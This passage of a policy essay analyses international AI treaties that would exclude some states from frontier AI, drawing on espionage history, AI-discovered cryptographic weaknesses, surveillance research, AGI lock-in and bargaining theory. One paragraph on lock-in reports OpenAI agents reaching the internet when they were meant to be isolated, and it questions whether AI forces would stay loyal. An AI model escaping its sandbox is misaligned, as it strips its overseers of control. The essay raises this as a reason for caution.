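India's nuclear programme shows how early warning can help a leader and how a follower can evade it. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test. By 1998 Indian engineers knew when the satellites passed overhead, and they did much of the work at night. The CIA missed the preparations, and India tested that May.

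Spying can also affect the terms of a treaty. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted a battle fleet 70% as large as the American one. American codebreakers read a cable in which Tokyo told its negotiators that they could settle for 60% if necessary. The American delegation held out for 60% and got it. The ratio did not last, though, because Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty and was free of the limits two years later.

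AI could make this kind of spying far cheaper. Suppose a follower has 10,000 AI researchers who each write 5,000 words a day in messages and notes. Reading all 50 million words would take more than 400 full-time analysts, and few analysts know both the language and the subject. If using a model cost $1 per million tokens (fragments of words), it could read everything for under $100 a day. The leader would still have to obtain the messages, but would no longer have to choose which to read.

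Early warning would be most useful against the slow parts of catching up. A chip factory takes years to build, which gives the leading state time to block equipment sales or put pressure on suppliers. But a spy can copy a model in a day, and the leading state may find out only when a rival starts using it. Warning also helps only if the leading state can act on it. The United States knew a good deal about North Korea's nuclear programme and still failed to stop it.

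### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

AI has recently given a few American companies, and then their government, knowledge that could help with spying. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The three bodies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's job is both to intercept foreign communications and to protect American ones.

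In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks between the companies and the government had begun in the summer. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

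Britain learned of the discovery through its alliance with the United States. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was told through classified channels. The centre's technology chief called it new and valid but would not identify the algorithms.

Almost everyone else has had to guess what the secret finding is, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outside experts have been working from hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the finding may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. These curves protect much of the internet's traffic.

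Even a government that changes its encryption now cannot protect messages that others have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and a leading state could do the same. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule adds the years a government needs to replace its encryption to the years its secrets must last. If a rival can break the old encryption in less than that total, the secrets are at risk. A foreign ministry that needs three years to upgrade, and whose negotiating papers stay sensitive for five, is therefore exposed to any break in the next eight years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, but many governments will take much longer.

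Companies have been more open about less useful discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The weaknesses announced in December did affect such systems, and the companies kept the details secret. If this pattern continues, followers will wait longest to learn about the most useful discoveries.

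Proposed rules would also give the NSA a first look at significant results from AI code-breaking research and require security clearances for sensitive work, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 2026 Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding.

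None of this is evidence that the United States has used the weaknesses to spy on anyone. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, but only people with access to classified information could answer him. The NSA warned the public and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The joint statement says that the weaknesses do not affect the new standards, which any country can adopt.

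American banks and companies use the same encryption as everyone else, so if the government left foreigners exposed, it would expose Americans too. This risk limits how long a leader can exploit a weakness in a common standard. But a leader that had already upgraded its own systems would have less reason to warn others.

### What inspections would reveal

The NPT's inspections cover all nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear states choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would require an excluded state to disclose where its data centres are, how many chips they contain and what its researchers train on them. The leaders might inspect one another, but they would have good reasons, including safety, to hide the details of frontier work from everyone else.

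Inspections can also provide cover for spying. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment with United Nations arms inspectors in Iraq to listen to the Iraqi military, and had not told the UN agency.

Supervised access to the leaders' models could reveal even more about an excluded state than inspections. If the state's ministries, banks and laboratories relied on a foreign model, their drafts, accounts and research questions would pass through the provider's servers. The leading state could then learn which of the excluded state's projects were going well and what its government planned to ask for in the next round of talks. The excluded state could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but would have to accept an older model if the treaty had ended new releases.

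An inspectorate could avoid some of this exposure by telling other governments only whether a site complied. Excluded states would benefit from inspections too, since they would learn whether their neighbours were secretly building frontier systems. But a leader would still know far more about a follower's progress than the follower knew about the leader's, and an excluded state planning to leave the treaty would find it hard to prepare in secret.

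### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A hierarchy can also end from within, because the leading government falls or can no longer make people carry out its orders. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and East Germany's security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Britain governed India largely through Indian soldiers, police and clerks, and in February 1946 a mutiny by thousands of Indian sailors added to its doubts about whether it could keep ruling.

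The best measurements of AI's effect on popular resistance come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because protests often die down anyway. The economists therefore looked at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that it led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The technology seems to have made people less willing or less able to protest.

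The purchases also helped the companies that supplied the software. According to MIT News, companies that won facial-recognition contracts produced about 49% more software products in the following two years than before. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other in this field, so a government may not have to choose between controlling its people and keeping up in technology.

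The unrest data come from news reports, so censorship could make a heavily watched city look calmer than it is. Facial recognition can help police find protesters, but it cannot make the police obey orders. The study is therefore good evidence that AI helps a government deal with crowds, but much weaker evidence that a government with AI could survive a mutiny.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Facial recognition is far from the frontier, and a treaty on frontier AI would probably not restrict it. Governments in both leading and excluded states could use it to tighten control at home, so this would not by itself widen the gap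 between the two groups.

### Institutions that might last for millions of years

More capable AI could replace the police as well as help them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They ask whether AGI could prevent each of the things that have made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, social and technological change, and rebellion.

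Human institutions drift partly because each generation reinterprets what the founders wanted. An institution with AGI could store a detailed digital record of its goals, along with AI systems able to judge how those goals apply to new cases. It would not need to recruit and train new staff, because it could copy AI workers that already shared its goals and replace any that began to behave differently with a fresh copy of the original.

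Copies also protect the stored goals from damage. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, compares them once a year and restores any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, independently of the others, a majority will be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, this will happen about once in 2 billion years.

The remaining threats are outside attack and rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. If AI systems also ran its army and police, a refusal like the one in Leipzig would have to come from the AI systems themselves. A tiered regime led by the strongest states could develop into such an institution, but only if those states were willing to hand over far more power than any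 current proposal requires.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader and more cautious argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that events this century could have predictable effects on the very distant future even if nobody locks in a complete set of values. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the possible causes include institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. MacAskill is not confident that any of them will occur, but expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, which means that events this century would settle a substantial part of how good or bad the long-term future will be. This estimate is a personal judgement.

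MacAskill also discusses "lock-in escape velocity", in which a group that has secured its position for a while uses that time to find ways to secure it for longer. This would turn a durable advantage into an irreversible one. For example, a government that could rely on its AI police for 30 years might use that time to make them reliable for another 300.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values could stop changing. One power could take over and forbid any change, or competition could go on until the values best at spreading had won. Only a takeover would clearly protect the leaders of a tiered regime, because long competition might just as easily remove them.

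The lock-in argument also depends on AI systems that stay loyal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Comparing copies of a system catches damage to one of them, but not a flaw in the original, which every copy would share. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet when they were supposed to be isolated, which is a reason to doubt that a government could safely put such systems in control of its army. Rivalry is another obstacle, because the United States and China would each worry that a shared institution with its own AI forces might favour the other.

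But an excluded state has reason to worry about periods much shorter than millions of years. If AI staff kept a leading government in power for 50 years, it would outlast most plans for catching up. AI staff would also make the hierarchy less likely to collapse from the centre, as the Soviet bloc did. Democratic leaders could still lose elections, unless they used the same AI systems to avoid holding them.

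### How much a follower could hide

Followers can protect many of their secrets with the new encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old encryption. Attacks by AI could expose weak replacements before everyone depends on them and give people more confidence in those that survive. Green's optimism depends on some of the underlying mathematical problems staying hard even for AI.

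Encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but not on a device that a spy has hacked. AI models are now very good at breaking into networks, and followers may get the best defensive tools late. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. A government that the leaders were trying to hold back would be unlikely to be among them.

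Still, AI can help followers find and fix flaws in their own systems, as an industry letter reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) predicted for defenders generally. A follower with a model seven months behind the frontier could fix most of the flaws that an attacker using an equally old model would find, but it would remain exposed to those that only the newest models can detect. Keeping the most important research on computers with no outside connection would reduce that risk but slow the work.

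A follower could also mislead the leader. If a model can read 50 million words for under $100, another can write millions of words of false research notes for a modest sum. The follower's own researchers would need a way to tell which notes were real, and a spy might learn it too. A large data centre is harder to disguise than a nuclear test site because it uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat all year.

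More information would not always make the leader's decisions easier. Suppose it monitors 10,000 computing sites, of which ten are secretly training forbidden models. A system that detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm at 1% of innocent sites would flag about 110 sites, only about ten of them guilty. The leader could send inspectors to all 110, but bombing or sanctioning them all would punish about 100 innocent operators. If it waited for proof, it would lose some of the time that early detection had gained.

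## Why later withdrawal and renegotiation might fail

An excluded state would not need to prepare in secret if the treaty let it leave openly or ask for better terms. A government might accept a place in the lower tier because it expected to leave or renegotiate if the gap grew too wide. But both options depend on bargaining power, and the state might have the least of it by the time the gap was wide enough to make it want to use them.

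### Why a stronger state cannot promise to share

War harms both sides, so two states that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to. The first is that each side has secrets about its strength and a motive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem: no court or police force can hold a powerful state to its word, so if one state expects to be much stronger next year, its rival has little reason to believe it will stick to today's terms.

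In Fearon's argument, war can occur even when neither state is greedy and both understand each other's aims and agree about which is gaining strength. The declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the other side to attack. German leaders in 1914, for example, feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have broken that promise and pushed further there. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it probably made German leaders more willing to risk war.

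A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded territory from Finland, including some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. They fought, lost about a tenth of their territory and kept their independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops in during the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

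Joining a tiered regime would be a concession of this kind. An excluded state would give up frontier research, which might be its main source of future bargaining power, in return for promises about how the leaders would treat it once they were stronger.

### A worked bargain

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same condition behind preventive wars, coups and long civil wars. Two sides divide a flow of benefits. Either can contest the division by force, which destroys some of the benefits but lets the winner keep the rest for good. Bargaining breaks down if

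δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here B is the value of the whole flow, M₁ and M₂ are what the leader and the follower could each expect from a contest, and the discount factor, δ, is what a benefit next year is worth today. Bargaining fails when the coming improvement in the leader's position (the left side) is greater than what the two would save by not fighting (the right side).

To keep the follower from contesting now, the leader can hand over all of this year's flow. But the leader can't credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could take by force, so the most it can offer from later years is worth δ[B − M₁(t+1)] today. If that and this year's flow add up to less than M₂(t), the follower does better to contest.

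Suppose the flow is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so that the whole flow is worth 10. A contest reduces each side's payoff by 1. The follower would have a 40% chance of winning this year, but only a 5% chance from next year on.

A contest this year is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the follower and 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the leader. A contest next year would be worth −0.5 to the follower, so nobody would believe the follower's threat to start one, and the leader could keep everything. If the follower waits, it can therefore get at most this year's flow, which is worth 1.

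Both sides would do at least as well under a permanent split as in a contest if the follower received between 30% and 50% each year. At 40%, the follower would get 4 and the leader 6. But once the follower's chances of winning had fallen to 5%, the leader would gain by stopping the payments. The follower expects this, so it contests now, and the two sides lose a combined 2.

Powell's condition gives the same result. The leader could secure 8.5 by force next year, which is worth 7.65 today. This improves its position by 2.65, more than the 2 that peace would save.

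The bargain breaks down if the follower's chances in a later contest fall too far, and the threshold depends on who gains from avoiding that contest. If the leader dictates terms later, as in Fearon's model, the bargain breaks down once those chances drop below about 32%. If the follower gets all the gains from avoiding the contest, the threshold is about 12%.

The speed of the fall also matters. If the follower's chances fell by seven percentage points a year, from 40% to 5% over five years, the leader could always give up enough to prevent a contest, even while dictating terms. It would have to hand over 93% of the flow in the first year, 86% in the second, 79% in the third, 72% in the fourth, 20% in the fifth and nothing after that. The follower would receive a total of 3 in today's terms, the same as a contest was worth to it at the start.

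A gradual shift in power can therefore keep the peace while the hierarchy becomes closed to challenge. It also gives followers a reason to ask for benefits early. A government offered modest payments now and larger ones in ten years would do better to seek the larger payments first.

### When the follower cannot contest at all

Most excluded states are weaker than the follower in this example. If a follower's chance of winning is already 10%, a contest is worth nothing to it, and the leader can ignore its objections from the start. The commitment problem then leads the follower to acquiesce rather than fight. Kenya, for example, would either sign an AI treaty or stay out of it, and the leaders would carry on much as before.

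War is a more realistic worry for the few states that could do serious damage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. Rendall and colleagues also count war among the dangers of an AI race, partly because AI is hard to measure and both sides might expect to win. But they note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If so, the follower would regain bargaining power, and the leader would have more reason to keep its promises in the meantime.

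Uncertainty can also make war less likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten their survival. They think this would be very hard if the advantage were certain. But a rival might doubt that such an advantage was possible, or that the United States would get it or want to use it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, especially if the rival expected to catch up eventually.

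This kind of reassurance is less useful to an excluded state that wants a share of the gains. A leader can honestly promise never to invade Brazil and still refuse, for 50 years, to let it build frontier AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change states' incentives when their survival is at stake. That may be too pessimistic even about survival, and the stakes are lower for a promise to share income or technology. A smaller penalty could therefore make such a promise credible, but breaking it is also less likely to provoke a dangerous response.

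### How long a withdrawal would take

Withdrawal helps an excluded state only if it can do something useful after leaving. Suppose a treaty requires four months' notice and forbids excluded states from building very large data centres until their withdrawal takes effect. If a data centre then takes 12 months to build, the state must wait 16 months after announcing its withdrawal before it can train a frontier model there.

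At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November 2026 estimate, the leader's task horizon would grow about 22-fold in the 16 months before the new data centre opened. It would rise from 27 hours to nearly 590 hours, or almost 15 weeks of full-time work.

The delay depends heavily on what the treaty lets excluded states own before they leave:

| The withdrawing state's position | Months from notice to first training | Growth in the leader's horizon |
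|---|---|---|
| It must wait for the notice to expire, then build for 12 months | 16 | 22-fold |
| It may start the 12-month build when it gives notice | 12 | 10-fold |
| It must wait, but needs only a smaller site that takes four months | 8 | 5-fold |
| It already has a suitable data centre | 4 | 2-fold |

Twelve months is fast for building a gigawatt-scale data centre. Quartz (2026) reported that it was the shortest projected build time among the five due to open in 2026, and that it was for Colossus 2, a Memphis site belonging to the American company xAI. Epoch AI, which made the projection, counts from when builders begin clearing land or constructing to when the site can draw its first gigawatt. A government would also have to find the land, arrange a power supply and order the equipment, unless it had done so beforehand. Training the model would take further months.

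The calculation also assumes that the state can still get chips. A gigawatt site needs several hundred thousand of them, and nearly all come from companies in the leading countries or their allies. A state that gave notice would probably lose its suppliers within days. It could stockpile chips first, but inspectors would notice, and the leaders might stop the sales long before it left. Without chips, the delay would last until the state developed its own, which could easily take more than a decade.

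The pace of progress is uncertain, but errors in it don't change the result much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in either direction would put the 22-fold figure between about 16 and 31. The horizons were less certain, but an error that inflated them all by the same factor would leave their ratio unchanged.

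A larger problem is that a 22-fold increase in time horizon would not make the leader 22 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in length added roughly the same difficulty. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. With a 22-fold increase, the leader would have made about four and a half more doublings of progress.

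The withdrawing state would also make progress after giving notice. It could study whatever the leaders had published or sold, and imitating a frontier model has needed much less computation than inventing one. A state with good engineers and its own chips might build a respectable model within a year of announcing its withdrawal. It would still be behind, and the treaty might already have held it back for a decade.

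### Exit clauses for a different purpose

Negotiators have not usually designed exit clauses to let a weaker party catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how parties can end or leave eight agreements, including the NPT, the Paris climate agreement and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. None sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

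An excluded state could therefore remain bound by a treaty that had worked, because nothing would bring the treaty to an end. Suppose the leaders barred other states from frontier AI because nobody knew how to control advanced AI, and researchers then found a way. The reason for the restriction would be gone, but unless the treaty had a clause ending it, the excluded states would have to bargain for its removal as another concession.

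Finke's own proposal would limit the computing power that China and the NATO countries could use to train a model. The same limit would apply to every member, including the United States, so the proposal is closer to a universal cap than to a tiered regime. The agreement would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

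A member could also leave on four months' notice after "extraordinary events". Finke chose this period so that members could respond if a state outside the treaty acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre. The fastest frontier site so far took about four months to build, so members could leave and resume their own work before the outsider overtook them. The notice period is short for a treaty, and Finke cites a study of 86 agreements in which about 72% required longer.

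In a tiered regime, the same clause would give every state an equal right to leave, but it would favour the leaders. A leader that gave notice would already have chips, data centres and experienced staff, and could exceed the treaty's limits on the day it left. An excluded state would have to start building, and the leaders could use the four months' notice to block its purchases.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. That makes sense for a cap, because each departure weakens everyone's protection. But in a tiered regime that nearly every state had joined, excluded states that wanted to leave could rely only on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Its general rules normally let a state leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if all the other parties consent or the parties meant to allow withdrawal.

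The convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. A widening AI gap would probably not qualify, since people have been predicting it for years. The International Court of Justice has also read the exception narrowly. In 1997 it refused to let Hungary use the fall of communism, among other changes, to escape a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube.

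Legal rights matter less if a state is willing to break the rules, but a small country that broke them would give the leaders a reason to punish it. The leaders would face less danger if they broke the rules themselves. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It had signed the treaty with the Soviet Union when the two had roughly equal nuclear power. President George W. Bush said the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia called the decision a mistake but was too weak to prevent it. However, the United States had kept to the treaty for ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the change in relative power did not end the agreement at once.

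Japan's departure from the 1922 naval treaty is a more favorable precedent for followers. The treaty limited the American fleet as well as the Japanese one, so Japan had fallen no further behind when it left at the end of 1936. It still had shipyards and naval architects, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built. But after leaving, it had to compete with a much larger economy. By 1941 Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944, which was one of the reasons Japan went to war when it did.

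### What a broken promise would cost

Without a court to enforce a treaty, a leader's main reason to honour it may be its reputation. Finke points out that reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, and that nobody knows whether they will. In the worked bargain, a leader that gives the follower 30% of the flow will stop when the trade and cooperation it would lose by breaking its promise are worth less than that share. If AI made the flow ten times larger and trade with the follower stayed the same size, losing that trade could become a trivial penalty, even if it had once seemed severe.

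A government's behaviour today, when it needs allies and customers, is weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, where the government itself may change. An election can replace the people who made a promise, and great power can change the aims of those who stay. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the voters gained by it.

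The history of American treaties with Native American nations is about as bleak as this theory. In 1868, just after the Sioux and their allies had fought the army to a standstill, the United States promised the Sioux the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use". Prospectors found gold there in 1874. The army then defeated most of the Sioux, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

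### When strong states have conceded

Stronger parties have nevertheless given up a good deal, sometimes to opponents who could not have taken it by force. In 1977 the United States agreed by treaty to hand the Panama Canal to Panama, a country of fewer than two million people. Riots over the canal had killed more than 20 people in 1964, and American control had become an embarrassment throughout Latin America. The canal was also hard to defend against sabotage and too narrow for the largest American aircraft carriers. The treaties passed the Senate with one vote more than they needed.

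Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, but he kept to the treaties as president, and the United States completed the transfer at the end of 1999. A strong state thus kept its promise to a weak one for 22 years, through several changes of government. This counts against the type shift problem, though Donald Trump's threats to take the canal back show that even a completed concession may not be safe.

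Domestic politics can also wear down a leading state that is winning militarily. By about 1960 the French army had broken up most of the independence movement's forces inside Algeria. But the war was costly and divisive, and reports of torture had damaged its legitimacy in France and abroad. France accepted Algerian independence in 1962, and about nine in ten French voters approved the settlement in a referendum.

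Access to HIV drugs may be the closest parallel to access to AI. In the late 1990s, patents held mostly by American and European companies kept the price of a year's treatment above $10,000, far more than most patients in Africa could afford. When South Africa passed a law to allow cheaper medicines, 39 drug companies sued, and the American government took their side. AIDS activists then disrupted Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, and the government backed down. The companies dropped their case in 2001. Later that year, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license the production of patented drugs without the owners' consent.

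South Africa had no military or economic hold over the United States, so this is good evidence that appeals to legitimacy can move a leader. But the campaigners also had an alternative supplier, the Indian company Cipla, which had offered to sell a year's treatment for $350. Permission to copy the drugs was valuable because someone already knew how to make them. Permission to build frontier AI would be worth much less to a country that could not get chips. The drug companies' home governments could also give way without losing power. They might be less generous with a technology their armed forces relied on.

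Fear of revolt has produced deeper concessions. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed riots in several cities, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, presented it as a way to prevent revolution. The Act gave the vote to more of the middle class, though only about 18% of adult men in England and Wales could vote afterwards. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose model Powell uses, explain why rulers would extend the vote instead of just promising lower taxes or cheaper bread. Rulers can break such a promise once the crowds go home, but people who can vote keep some power to enforce it.

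Fearon similarly argues that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength so that its rivals have less reason to attack. In the 18th and 19th centuries, for example, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI leader could do the equivalent by giving followers hardware, or some control over its own, instead of promising them future benefits. The treaty's terms would have to settle which mechanisms could bind a leader in this way.

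Excluded populations are less able to frighten an AI leader than British rioters were to frighten Grey, because they live in other countries. Their best chance may be rivalry among the leaders, which helped Egypt during the Cold War. In 1956, the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it. The same year, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Egypt was losing the war, but it kept the canal after the United States refused to support the pound until Britain withdrew. The United States refused partly because it feared driving Arab countries towards Moscow.

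The United States and China could compete for friends in the same way, by offering better access to AI. A tiered regime would limit this competition, because each would have promised the other not to help excluded states reach the frontier. They could still offer generous access to permitted systems, and either might quietly offer more than the regime allowed to a country whose ports, minerals or votes it wanted.

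The other difficulty with relying on concessions is that they can take decades. Panama waited 13 years after the riots for a treaty, and another 22 for the canal, which was by then a little old-fashioned but still profitable. An excluded state that waited 35 years for access to AI would need the leading states to share whatever was then at the frontier, since the systems they had originally withheld would be of little use.

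## Terms that would have to be fixed before the gap opens

A state that doesn't want to wait decades for a concession has to secure its terms early, and its best chance is before it signs the treaty. Until then it can continue its own research, refuse to help track chips, and weaken the treaty's legitimacy by staying out. Once it has stopped its research and admitted inspectors, the leading states need much less from it.

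The time to bargain may be short. An episode of the podcast High Variance with Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that countries without a frontier laboratory may have only a few years to act. In June 2026 Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a coalition of rich democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

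Any term an excluded state wins should still bind the leader once the leader is much stronger. Most promises wouldn't, because the leader can break them just by stopping payments. A term is more likely to last if the leader would have to harm its own interests or act conspicuously to escape it, or if another strong state has its own reasons to enforce it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of assurance that a leader could offer. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leader pulls ahead but promises not to threaten other states' security, for example by not building weapons that undermine their nuclear deterrents. With a balance-of-power guarantee, it agrees not to pull far ahead at all. Leaders would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee. But if an unforeseen technology later threatened a follower that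 had accepted one, the follower might already be far behind and have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect followers to press for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have economic and military weight.

### A cap that also stops the leaders

The most direct way to keep a leader from pulling ahead is to stop everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would do this. The treaty's main aim is to prevent human extinction, but its limits would also affect the gap between states.

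The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. Owners of older, larger models could keep using them, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

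Limiting computation would not be enough, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that pace, a training run at the limit would achieve as much as one about 240 times larger does today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into better AI chips, but it allows research on specific applications such as drug discovery.

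These limits would bind the United States and China too, but the two would have powers no other member had. They would be the only initial members of the executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. They would receive everything inspections revealed. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed on them, whereas an amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all members. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not block anything.

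Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that stayed out. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, so withdrawing would not help it catch up. It is hard to imagine the United States giving up its chips if it withdrew, or anyone forcing it to, so in practice this rule would bind only weaker members.

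The agreement has no end date, unlike Finke's proposed five-year cap. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers had shown for several years that they could keep AI systems to human aims. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further. But the treaty text sets no such conditions, so the council would decide.

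### What the cap would leave in place

A cap on training lets followers catch up only if it is above what the leaders have already used, and this one is far below that. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit, and the largest American models probably took hundreds of times the limit. The owners of these models could keep running them, but a follower could not train an equivalent, and inspections would not give the follower access to other countries' models unless the owners agreed.

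The cap's starting date could matter as much to followers as the limit. Followers could still use open-weight models released before the agreement. If the agreement had taken effect in early December 2026, the best of these would have been about three months behind the published frontier, so the cap would have frozen a fairly small gap. But a leader that expected a cap would have good reason to train the best model it could before the starting date and keep the weights private.

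A frozen gap in technology can still produce a lasting gap in income. Suppose the leader's AI is 50% better than the follower's and neither can improve. In Sytsma's model for RAND, with ample hardware, ρ at 0.15 and λz at −0.20, the leader would end up using AI about 35% more widely and earning about twice as much per person. The income gap would then stay the same size, since better AI could no longer help build better AI. This outcome is much milder than the runaway cases.

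The leaders' advantage in chips would shrink only slowly. Members could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, and chips last only a few years, so a rich follower could buy a larger share of each new generation. To make its own chips, it would need chip-making equipment, which could be transferred only with American and Chinese consent. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year.

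The advantage in talent would last too, at least for a while. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, who know methods their employers have never published. The agreement would stop the researchers from improving the prohibited methods and from teaching them to anyone else. If the halt lasted decades, most of these researchers would retire, but their companies would still have the code.

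While the cap held, neither the United States nor China could use better AI to become much stronger, and each would watch the other for cheating. But followers would depend on that rivalry continuing. If the two leaders agreed to exempt themselves, or to run the later development project alone, they could turn the cap into a tiered regime without anyone else's consent. Followers would therefore do well to insist, before signing, on a vote on amendments and a guaranteed place in any later project.

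### Guarantees built into chips

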